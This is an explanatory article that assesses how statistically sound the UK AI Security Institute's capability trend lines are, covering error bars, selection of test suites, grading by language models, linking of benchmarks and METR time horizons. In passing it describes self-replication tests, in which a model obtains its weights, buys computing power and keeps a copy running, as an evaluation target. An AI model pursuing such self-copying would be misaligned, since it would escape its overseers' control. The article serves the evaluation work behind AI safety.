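# How valid are the UK AI Security Institute's capability trend lines?

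## What did the AI Security Institute publish, and how does it draw a trend line?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models for abilities that could endanger national security or public safety. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. It started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. AISI mainly tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. It tests them before and after companies deploy them, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

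The testing began in November 2023. For two years AISI shared its results mainly within government and with the AI companies, as it explained in AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The first public overview came on 18 December 2025: AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, or the Trends Report for short. It draws on tests of more than 30 models and concentrates on models that came out between 2022 and October 2025. No chart carries the name of a model or a developer, because AISI wanted to show general trends and not to rank companies. (It does name models in reports on particular systems, such as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).)

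Much of the Trends Report covers subjects other than capability trends, such as the strength of companies' safeguards and the number of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. The trend lines examined here cover cyber attack and defence, chemistry and biology, long software tasks, and the skills an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers, and they all go up. Better models would cause this rise, but so could easier tests or more skilful testers. Telling these explanations apart first requires knowing how AISI produces a single point on a chart.

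### From attempts to a point

The word "model" usually means an AI system that a company offers under one name. That name can cover several checkpoints, or saved versions, because developers often keep training and adjusting a model after its first release. AISI tests a checkpoint through a connection that the developer provides.

On its own, a language model only produces text. To have it carry out a task on a computer, testers use a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's output to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and feeds the results back so that the model can work through many steps. Elicitation is everything testers do to try to get the model's best performance, including wording the instructions, choosing the tools and scaffold, and setting the token budget. The token budget is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write in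 one attempt. In one cyber experiment, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

AISI then runs the model on a test suite, a fixed collection of tasks. The biology and chemistry suites each hold more than 280 open-ended questions. For self-replication, AISI used 11 of the 20 tests in RepliBench, its own suite, which includes tasks such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Many cyber tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. AISI does not state how many tasks its cyber and software suites contain.

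The model attempts every task 10 times unless the chart's caption gives another number. If it succeeds three times out of 10, its success rate on that task is 0.3. AISI averages these rates over all the tasks in the suite, and the average is the height of the point. Every task has the same weight, regardless of difficulty.

A few charts use a different method. AISI uses language models to score written laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component. For questions about laboratory photographs, AISI ran 20 attempts per task instead of 10.

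Most points also carry an error bar. AISI takes the success rates of the individual tasks, computes their standard deviation *s*, and divides by the square root of the number of tasks *n*:

standard error = *s* / √*n*

Suppose a model attempts each of five tasks ten times, and its success rates are 100%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 0%. The average is 50%. The standard deviation is about 41 percentage points, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of about 18 points. With 20 tasks and the same standard deviation, the standard error would fall to about 9 points. Running each of the original five tasks a hundred times would hardly reduce the standard error, because it comes mostly from differences between the tasks. The error bar shows the uncertainty about how the model would do on average over other tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for the scaffold, the token budget or the checkpoint.

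Each point's horizontal position is the date the developer first released the model. This is not the date of the test, and it may not be the date of the checkpoint. According to a note on the cyber chart in the PDF edition of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), models began to average above 20% on the easiest tasks in the last quarter of 2022. AISI did not exist then, so it must have tested those models at least ten months after their release. It must also have tested most of the models dated 2023 after their release, though with shorter delays. Testing older models later can be an advantage, because they can be given the same tasks as newer ones.

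### From points to a line

AISI draws a best-so-far line through the points. At each date, the line shows the highest score of any tested model released by then, so it can rise or stay flat but never fall. For example, if four models released in January, April, July and October scored 20%, 15%, 35% and 30%, the line would start at 20%, stay there in April, rise to 35% in July and stay there in October.

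This works well for showing what the best available model could do at a given date, for which the April model in the example is irrelevant. But the line does not describe the typical model, and its height at any date depends on a single result.

For cyber tasks, AISI also plots a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given chance of success, here 50%. Length means the time a human expert would need, which experts estimated for the tasks in AISI's cyber suite. The method comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.

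### The headline figures

The Trends Report contains dozens of numbers. The five claims below carry most of its case that capabilities are rising fast.

| Measure | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks, average success rate | about 10% (late 2023 to early 2024) | 50% (third quarter of 2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour, average success rate | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
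| Self-replication tasks, average success rate | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Cyber time horizon at 50% success | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour (mid-2025), doubling about every eight months |
| Open-ended biology questions, score relative to experts | 40% below (2022) | up to 60% above (2025) |

For the first row, AISI's summary gives the starting point as "just over 10%" in early 2024, while the body of the text gives it as under 9% in late 2023. Both can be right, since the dates differ, but the first gives a rise of nearly five times and the second a rise of more than five and a half. AISI also defines "apprentice" in two ways, as less than one year of experience in the list of milestones and as one to three years in the glossary. This matters to anyone who wants to relate the 50% to human ability. Neither discrepancy comes close to explaining a rise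 of 40 percentage points.

Averages also hide considerable differences between tasks. AISI reports that in the third quarter of 2025, the best score on the self-replication tests was 84% for obtaining computing power and 46% for copying a model onto it. In cybersecurity, the best models reached 50% on apprentice tasks in the same year that a model first completed a task meant for an expert with ten years of experience.

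AISI calls the eight-month doubling time an estimated upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter. In May 2026, AISI reported that the rate had increased and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. By December 2026, it was calling progress since April "striking", in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The figures in the table therefore show where models stood in 2025 and are not a guide to the present frontier.

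### Scores relative to experts

The last row of the table uses a different scale from the others, and it is easy to misread. For the biology and chemistry questions AISI first gave the same test to people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience, then expressed each model's score as a proportion of theirs. To recover the share of correct answers, multiply the experts' score by one plus the model's lead:

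model's score = experts' score × (1 + lead)

Experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model with a 60% lead got about 61% correct (38% × 1.6). The models of 2022, at 40% below the experts, got about 23%. For advice on laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, AISI puts the best models almost 90% above the experts' score of 44%, or at about 84% correct (44% × 1.9). That lead is relative to the experts' score on questions that AISI made difficult on purpose, so it doesn't imply a near-perfect score or an ability beyond any scientist's.

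The size of a model's lead over experts depends on the experts' score as much as on the model's. When a model's score rises by ten percentage points, its lead grows by 26 percentage points if experts score 38%, as they did on the biology questions, but by only 21 if they score 48%, as they did on the chemistry questions. A perfect score would be 163% above the biology baseline and 108% above the chemistry one. On one of the photograph tasks, experts scored 64%, so no model could lead by more than 56%. A higher line for biology than for chemistry on the same chart therefore doesn't mean that models answer more biology questions correctly. A model 20% above the experts in both subjects would answer 46% of the biology questions and 58% of the chemistry questions correctly.

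None of this changes the direction of a trend if AISI kept the baseline fixed, but it does change how steep the trend looks. A reader who wants to compare subjects should convert the scores back first.

### AISI's own caveats

AISI presents the Trends Report as an illustration of high-level trends. It says the report does not benchmark or compare particular models or developers, and warns readers not to treat it as a forecast. In a companion post, AISI adds that the trends are "not guaranteed to continue", though it thinks people should take seriously the possibility that they will.

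The UK government expects more of the report. In its factsheet, it promises a "clear, authoritative picture" of what frontier systems can and cannot do, and lists policy decisions among the uses of the findings. Policymakers who see a doubling time will probably extrapolate from it, despite the report's warning. But even readers who predict nothing are relying on the claim that the abilities of the best models grew by roughly as much as the lines rose.

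On that claim the appendix to the Trends Report makes several admissions:

- Success on controlled tasks may not carry over to real use, where delays, costs and the difficulty of fitting a model into other systems also count.
- The results are a snapshot that may miss very recent models, and developers can change a model after its release.
- AISI may underestimate the ceiling of capabilities, since it often cannot fine-tune models (train them further for a task), does not give them the most computing power it could, and does not always build a scaffold to suit the model.
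- For some models released before 2025 AISI tested a later checkpoint but plotted it at the original release date.
- Some of the checkpoints that AISI tested were not yet public, or had different safeguards from the public version.
- AISI withholds its methods for high-risk tasks so as not to help people who would misuse them.
- Small differences between points may mean nothing.

These do not all affect a trend in the same way. If AISI underestimated every model by the same amount, each line would sit too low but its slope would be correct. The slope would be wrong only if the underestimate grew or shrank over the years. The late checkpoints do flatten the line, because if a developer improved a model after its release, AISI credited the improvement to the release date. This raises the older points and makes later progress look smaller. AISI likewise says that it may be underestimating the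 pace of progress in places.

AISI does not state anywhere in the Trends Report whether it used the same tasks, scaffold and token budget for all the models on a given line.

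## Could chance and the choice of models make the lines rise on their own?

Even if AISI had given every model on a chart the same tasks, scaffold and token budget, the line could still rise without any real progress. It shows the best score so far, so it goes up when a model sets a record by luck and doesn't come down when a later model is unlucky.

### The luck of the highest score

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Thirty equally able models come out one after another, each with a true success rate of 40% on a suite of 30 tasks. Testers give each model 10 attempts at every task, or 300 attempts in all. The scores will scatter around 40% with a standard error of

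√(0.4 × 0.6 / 300) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

This is the run-to-run error, which is roughly how much a score would change if testers ran the same model on the same tasks again. The formula gives the largest possible error for an average score of 40%, which occurs when all the tasks are equally hard. Tasks that a model always or never solves add no run-to-run error.

On average, the highest of 30 such scores is about two standard errors above the true score. The line therefore climbs to almost 46%, even though no model's true score is above 40%.

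| Equally able models tested so far | Expected height of the line |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% |
| 5 | 43.3% |
| 10 | 44.4% |
| 30 | 45.8% |
| 100 | 47.1% |

AISI reports a rise of about 40 points on apprentice-level cyber tasks. If the suite had 30 tasks, luck of this kind would account for less than 6 of those points, and probably fewer, because real models differ in ability. A weak model from 2023 has no realistic chance of beating a strong one from 2025, so only a few models could set the record at any time.

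Luck affects scores more when a suite has fewer tasks. With AISI's 11 self-replication tasks, the best of 30 equally capable models could be expected to score up to 9.5 points too high. But AISI reports that scores rose from under 5% to over 60% and that two models passed 60%, so the end of that line doesn't depend on a single lucky result.

Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for 14 public benchmarks by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks, ranking the models on each sample, and measuring how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After scaling the result to the full number of tasks, the paper found that top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high, with the largest figure coming from a suite of only 50 tasks. Keeping a suite private, as AISI does with many of its own,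 does not prevent this bias, because it comes from sampling noise and not from developers' knowledge of the questions.

The winner's curse affects single steps much more than whole lines. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the record rose 13 times in 2025. Seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points, the amount by which Xu and colleagues estimate that the leaders' scores are inflated. The comparison is rough because their estimate is for the leaders in early 2026, not for earlier record-holders. AISI reports no suite with as many as 500 tasks, so the inflation may be larger in its results.

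### What the error bars measure

AISI's error bars, unlike the run-to-run error above, show how uncertain a score is as a guide to other tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits this uncertainty into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + run-to-run variance ÷ attempts per task) ÷ number of tasks

In one of his examples, success rates on the tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the run-to-run variance of a single attempt averages 1/6. With 30 tasks and 10 attempts at each, the standard error is 5.8 points. Unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 5.3 points.

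The choice of tasks matters less when the question is whether one model is better than another. If both took the same 30 tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and part of the error cancels. The standard error of the difference between models A and B is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *r* × SE_A × SE_B)

where *r* is the correlation between their scores on individual tasks. Two models with standard errors of 5.8 points have an error of 8.2 on the difference if *r* is 0, but only 5.8 if *r* is 0.5. Checking whether two error bars overlap is therefore a poor way to compare models that took the same tasks.

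Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much this can matter on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems and the analyst ignores that they took the same test, their scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. AISI's ten attempts per task therefore improve comparisons between models by more than its error bars show. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models, as a trend line would need. But readers can't apply it to AISI's charts, which give only averages, and differences in task difficulty don't cancel out if the models took different tasks.

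In other cases the error bars are too short. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. On tests with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and on smaller tests they contained it even less often. At scores of 0% or 100%, the error bars have zero length because the results don't vary. This happens on one AISI task that involves retrieving DNA sequences from a database, where models reach 100% on the easier version. A model that fails every attempt at every expert-level cyber task would also have no error bar, though its true success rate might be above zero.

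### Related tasks and AI graders

The standard-error formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. But tasks often come in families, and a model that can do one task in a family can usually do the others. When Miller allowed for this on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. On two other tests, it grew by 10% and 88%.

In the Trends Report, AISI treats every task as independent, but its 11 self-replication tasks fall into four groups: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model, and keeping the copy running. If models always did equally well on all the tasks in a group, the suite would in effect contain four tasks, and the error bar should be about 1.7 times as long. AISI has written that conventional statistics are often inadequate for grouped tasks and small samples,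 and it has published an alternative called HiBayES.

The problem may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If AISI's are too small by the same amount, its error bars should be 1.7 to 2.5 times as long.

Grading is another source of error that extra attempts do not remove. AISI uses language models to grade laboratory protocols and open-ended science answers, and a grader that is too generous to a certain kind of answer will probably be too generous on every attempt. Cyber exercises with a hidden text avoid this problem because a program can check whether the model found the right text.

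In *Skewed Score* (2025), Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, most of them at AISI, list known biases of this kind, including a preference for long answers and for the grader's own writing. They propose a statistical model that predicts each score from the grader, the model under test and features such as answer length, so that analysts can tell consistent bias from random disagreement. Their examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure how biased AISI's graders are.

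Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give more direct evidence in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. On AISI's finished question sets, the grader's agreement with human experts was typically between 0.75 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They found no sign that graders favoured their own answers, but they warn that a grader that works well on a weak model's answers may not work well on a stronger model's. When a system is much more capable than its predecessors or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts typically check the grading by marking 50 of its answers for each question set themselves.

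Fifty answers are enough to detect a large bias in the grader but not a small one. If the grader and the experts disagreed about whether an answer was correct in one case out of ten, the standard error of the grader's net bias would be about 4.5 points, and a bias of up to 9 points could be indistinguishable from chance.

The instructions given to a grader also affect its grades. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared AI grades with expert grades on four sets of answers, two of them in biology. Giving the grader a single rubric reduced its average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale, relative to their baseline graders. Errors in individual grades can cancel in an average, so these figures do not directly measure bias in AISI's scores. But changing the grader partway along a line could move the line, and AISI does not say in the Trends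 Report whether it graded old and new answers in the same way.

The grader could create a false trend only if it scored newer models more generously, for example because they wrote longer answers. On the biology questions, the best score rose by about 38 points, from 23% to 61%. AISI's expert checks should have caught a change in the grader's bias of that size, but might have missed a change of a few points.

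### The first model to succeed

Some of the most quotable findings in the Trends Report are firsts, such as the first time a model completed an expert-level cyber task, in the second quarter of 2025. A first is an extreme value, like the highest of many scores, and it depends heavily on how often testers try.

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will probably fail if it gets 10 attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

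1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Ten tasks with ten attempts each would be enough for that. So a first success shows the task is possible for the model, but gives little evidence of whether the model can do it reliably.

The date of the first success also depends partly on luck. Suppose four models are released six months apart, and their chances of success per attempt are 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%. If each gets 100 attempts, their chances of being the first to succeed are 18%, 32%, 31% and 16%, with a 2% chance that none succeeds. Ability grows steadily in this example, yet the first success could easily come a year earlier or later. More tasks or more attempts would tend to bring it forward. Failure by the earlier models isn't strong evidence that they can't do the task, since a model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%.

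Milestones based on averages are less affected by chance. AISI dates the first model to beat its biology experts to the first quarter of 2024. The best biology score rose by roughly 13 points a year, and with more than 280 questions its standard error is probably around 2 points. Chance could therefore easily move that date by about two months. Uncertainty about the experts' average adds to this.

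### Which models did AISI test?

AISI says it focused on frontier models that people were likely to use in high-stakes settings. It does not say how many models it tested from each year, and it does not list the models on each chart.

If AISI tested more models from later years, there were more chances for one of them to set a record by luck. The effect is small, since going from five to 30 equally able models in the table above raises the line by only 2.5 points. Leaving out weak releases distorts the line even less, because a model that scores below the record doesn't move it. But leaving them out can give readers the false impression that nearly every new model is an advance.

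Missing a strong early model would be more serious, since the line would start too low and the rise would look too large. This could have happened, because AISI had to choose its oldest models in hindsight. But the rise on apprentice-level cyber tasks would disappear only if AISI had missed a 2023 model that could complete half of them. Such a model would have been far ahead of everything AISI tested from 2024. According to a note on AISI's cyber chart, models only began to average above 20% on these tasks in the last quarter of that year. Missing a strong recent model would make progress look too slow.

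The lack of a list of models is a bigger problem when comparing charts. If one chart includes 30 models and another includes ten, or if a strong model appears on only one of them, one line can be steeper than the other even if the two abilities grew at the same rate.

### How much of the rise is left?

The large rises remain even when several of these errors occur together. Suppose again that the apprentice-level cyber suite has 30 tasks. Subtracting 6 points for luck in the highest score leaves 35 of the 41 points between 9% and 50%. If the standard error of the difference is 2.5 times the 5.8 points assumed so far, the remaining rise is still 2.4 times its standard error. With only 10 tasks, the same assumptions would leave a rise just 1.2 times its standard error, so it would help if AISI published the size of the suite. Even then, the doubt would be about cyber tasks in general, because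 run-to-run luck could not produce such a rise on the tasks AISI used, if they were the same throughout.

The biology result is firmer because the suite is much larger. If we subtract 2 points for luck and 9 for grading that has become more lenient, and multiply the standard error by the same factor of 2.5, the remaining rise is still more than five times the enlarged standard error.

On a 30-task suite, chance variation between runs can easily separate two equally good models by 8 points, so a new record that beats the old one by 3 or 4 points is weak evidence of progress. The same variation makes any doubling time fitted to the data points uncertain. The evidence for the expert-level cyber milestone supports the claim that by mid-2025 at least one model could sometimes complete such a task, but it doesn't show that earlier models could not.

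## What happens to a trend when the test suite changes?

AISI's cyber suite has roughly doubled in size since late 2024. AISI used 47 cyber challenges when it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic released that model in October 2024. By July 2026 the suite had 96 tasks, according to a footnote in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI drew the lines in the Trends Report between these two counts. If newer models took harder or easier tasks than older ones, part of each line's slope comes from the tasks rather than the models.

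### What AISI discloses about its tasks

In the Trends Report, AISI describes the tasks behind its main charts as "representative subsets of our full suite" but doesn't explain how it chose them. It gives no reason for leaving out nine of the 20 RepliBench tests. AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack in several steps. One range has nine flags to find, but the chart covers only the first three, none of which AISI rates above apprentice level. The biology and chemistry questions are private, so outsiders can't judge whether they suit the purpose. AISI doesn't say when it added or dropped tasks, or whether it reran older models on the current ones.

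AISI's other publications suggest that it often keeps scores comparable when its tests change. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from about a year after testing began, says that AISI regularly considers changing its tests and periodically runs its suites on publicly available models to get baselines for new ones. In 2026 AISI published a chart of cyber scores for named models going back to November 2022. For the July 2026 comparison, it used only 70 of its 96 tasks "to enable historical comparisons".

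This is good practice, but it doesn't show whether AISI tested the 2023 and 2025 models in the Trends Report on the same tasks. At least 23 of those 70 tasks were not among the 47 that AISI used in 2024. A comparison with models from that time uses the same tasks only if AISI later ran those models on the additional ones.

The footnote also lists 18 tasks for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts. If AISI used the same tasks in 2025, the apprentice line is based on slightly fewer tasks than the 30 assumed above, and the expert line is based on so few that reliably solving one more would raise a model's score by 12.5 percentage points.

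### How a change of tasks bends a line

A trend line is most reliable when every model on it was tested on the same tasks. The rise on those tasks is then real, though a different suite might have given a steeper or flatter line.

If testers give newer models a new suite instead, the error equals the difference in difficulty between the two suites, and it can be as large as the trend. Testers usually write new tasks because the best models have become too good at the old ones, so the new suite is harder and the line comes out too flat. Repairing a suite can make the line too steep. If a task's scoring program rejects correct answers, the task lowers every model's average, and removing it raises the score of every model tested afterwards.

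Choosing a subset after seeing the results is riskier, because testers can favour tasks that show a clear trend, even without meaning to. Suppose scores on 20 tests rise by 40 points on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points between tests. The 11 tests with the largest rises would rise by about 57 points on average. Nothing suggests that AISI chose its tests this way, and it may have left some out because they were expensive or faulty. But a rule that seems sensible, such as dropping every task that no model can solve because it provides no information, can produce the same bias by making the average rise faster.

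AISI reports a rise of more than 55 points on 11 of the 20 self-replication tests. If models had made no progress on the nine tests it left out, the rise over all 20 would still be about 30 points (55 × 11/20). Selecting those 11 tests could therefore account for up to 45% of the reported rise. It could account for all of it only if models had become much worse at the other nine.

### Putting two suites on one scale

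Testers can change a suite without breaking the line if they link the old suite to the new one. They can keep some old tasks in the new suite as anchor tasks, which both older and newer models take, or they can run some models on both suites. The calculation is similar in either case. An invented example uses three models, with model 2 as the link:

| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30% | not tested |
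| Model 2 | 60% | 20% |
| Model 3 | not tested | 50% |

If a chart showed model 2's result on suite A next to model 3's on suite B, performance would seem to fall from 60% to 50%. But model 2 scored only 20% on suite B, so suite B is much harder. To work out how much harder, the testers convert each success rate *p* into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Log-odds are zero at a success rate of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and they have no upper or lower limit. Model 2's log-odds are 0.41 on suite A and −1.39 on suite B, a difference of 1.79 when calculated before rounding. Model 3's log-odds on suite B are 0, so adding 1.79 gives its expected log-odds on suite A, equivalent to a success rate of about 86%. Model 3 is therefore well ahead of model 2, although its raw score is lower.

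The estimate depends heavily on model 2's score on suite B. If that score had been 15%, the same calculation would put model 3 at 89% on suite A, and if it had been 25%, at 82%. Running more models on both suites, or keeping more anchor tasks, would reduce this error.

The main assumption is that a single ability drives the scores on both suites, and more data would not remove it. Suppose suite A tests attacks on websites, suite B tests the analysis of compiled programs, and model 3's developer trained it mainly to analyse compiled programs. Model 3 could then score 50% on suite B and still only 60% on suite A, and the link would show 26 points of progress that never happened. Running several models on both suites can at least expose the problem, because estimates of how much harder suite B is will differ from model to model.

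The calculation also assumes that a given gain in ability raises the log-odds by the same amount on both suites. If that gain raised them twice as much on suite B, model 3 would score only 75% on suite A.

### METR's change of suite

METR's time horizon moved considerably when METR revised its test suite in January 2026, although it should be less sensitive to such changes than a percentage because it puts every task on a common scale of human working time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15, and changed the definition or human time estimate of 53 others. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite were carried over unchanged.

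METR then measured 14 of its 33 models again. It skipped the rest because developers had withdrawn them, they needed major scaffold changes, or they had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The table gives 50% time horizons in minutes for seven of the 14.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
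| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

When METR changed its test suite, its estimates fell for the oldest models and rose for the newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

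METR had also switched to new testing software, so it checked whether the software had caused the change in the trend. When it kept the old software and changed only the tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 56, and o3's rose from 94 to 116. The new tasks alone therefore made the trend steeper.

METR could see the effect of changing the suite because it re-ran older models on the new one. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one. If METR had kept the old estimate for GPT-4 and used the new one for Claude Opus 4.5, the growth would have been 59-fold, which would have hidden most of the difference between the suites. METR's longer trend, which starts in 2019, has this weakness. Its doubling time is 196 days with either suite, but both versions use the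 old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

A change of the same proportion would shorten the eight-month doubling time in AISI's Trends Report to about six months or lengthen it to about ten. That would matter for a forecast, but it is far too small a change to flatten a rising line.

A suite's mix of task lengths can affect how fast models seem to improve, because the time a task takes a person is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

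Different suites can also give different results for the same field. Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). He estimated that the best models at the time had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. AISI's figures for mid-2025 were a horizon of over an hour and a doubling time of eight months. Peters used single-shot tests and relied heavily on AI to estimate human times, so the difference in tasks is not the only possible explanation for the gap.

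METR has since changed its tasks again. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models do worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding, so a suite with more judgment tasks will give a lower estimate of their capabilities.

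### Joining dozens of benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses linking on a much larger scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and many models have taken only a few of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original method, which predicts each score from three numbers:

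expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The paper estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Those scores fill less than a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark, so the scale depends on models tested on several benchmarks to connect those benchmarks.

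Estimating the slopes avoids assuming that the same improvement affects every suite equally. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows that the effects differ between two benchmarks of the same difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. The index has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

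The assumption of a single ability remains, and Ho and colleagues tested how well it holds. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on software tasks and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. One number summarises overall progress fairly well but can overstate or understate a particular skill.

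This limits what the index can show about AISI's separate lines for cyber, biology and software. Epoch AI publishes indices for particular fields, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to compare long-term progress between fields, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace. The general index also contains almost no cyber benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a cyber version.

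New results may also shift the scores of older models on a linked scale, even if nobody has tested those models again, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. Changes of pace are even harder to establish. Ho and colleagues found that the annual growth of the best models' capability nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 units to 0.69. But when they applied the same procedure to simulated data without any acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. The method therefore provides much better evidence for a long rise than for a recent acceleration.

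AISI could do this calculation in more detail with its own data, because it already computes a success rate for every task. Ho and colleagues had to use average scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

### When two suites give different answers

The Trends Report shows how much the choice of suite can matter. AISI measured how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones by counting the time from the release of a leading closed model to the release of the first open model to match it. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time combined eight benchmarks in subjects such as maths and coding, the lag was about four months. On METR's time-horizon tasks, it was up to eight months.

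AISI suggests that developers behind the frontier may be tuning their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or that open models may struggle more with long, multi-step tasks. If the first explanation is right, the smaller lag is partly an illusion. If the second is right, both figures are correct and measure different abilities.

AISI's own tests in July 2026 produced a similar split. On short cyber tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a corporate network, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. But AISI would get a different answer if it linked the two kinds of test through GLM-5.2 rather than through a closed model.

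The choice of suite also affects whether the lag seems to be shrinking. AISI says the lag has narrowed to between four and seven months, from between six and ten in its internal cyber tests for most of 2025. Compared with the Trends Report's range of four to eight months, which came from outside data, the lag has hardly narrowed. The internal tests are the better comparison because they cover the same field, although AISI describes them only as "similar".

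### Scores that reach the top

Even an unchanged suite stops measuring progress once the best models solve nearly everything in it. Epoch AI says this saturation usually takes one to three years. Models already reach 100% on the easier DNA-retrieval task, so its line can't rise any further, however much they improve. AISI could keep measuring progress because it also included a harder version, on which scores were still rising.

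Percentages distort progress well before they reach 100%. A gain of one unit of log-odds takes a model from 50% to 73%, but only from 90% to 96%, or from 5% to 13%. Steady progress therefore looks slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The choice of scale can also change which of two trends looks faster. AISI's apprentice-level cyber score rose by 41 points, from 9% to 50%, and its score on software tasks of an hour or more rose by at least 35, from under 5% to over 40%. In log-odds, the cyber rise is about 2.3 and the software rise is at least 2.5. Neither scale is correct, since the two suites may have different slopes, but the percentages alone don't show that cyber skills grew faster.

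Time horizons have no such ceiling, but they become unreliable when a suite has too few tasks that the best models fail. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Small decisions in the analysis then matter more. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Such a correction flattens the trend even though the models and tasks have not changed.

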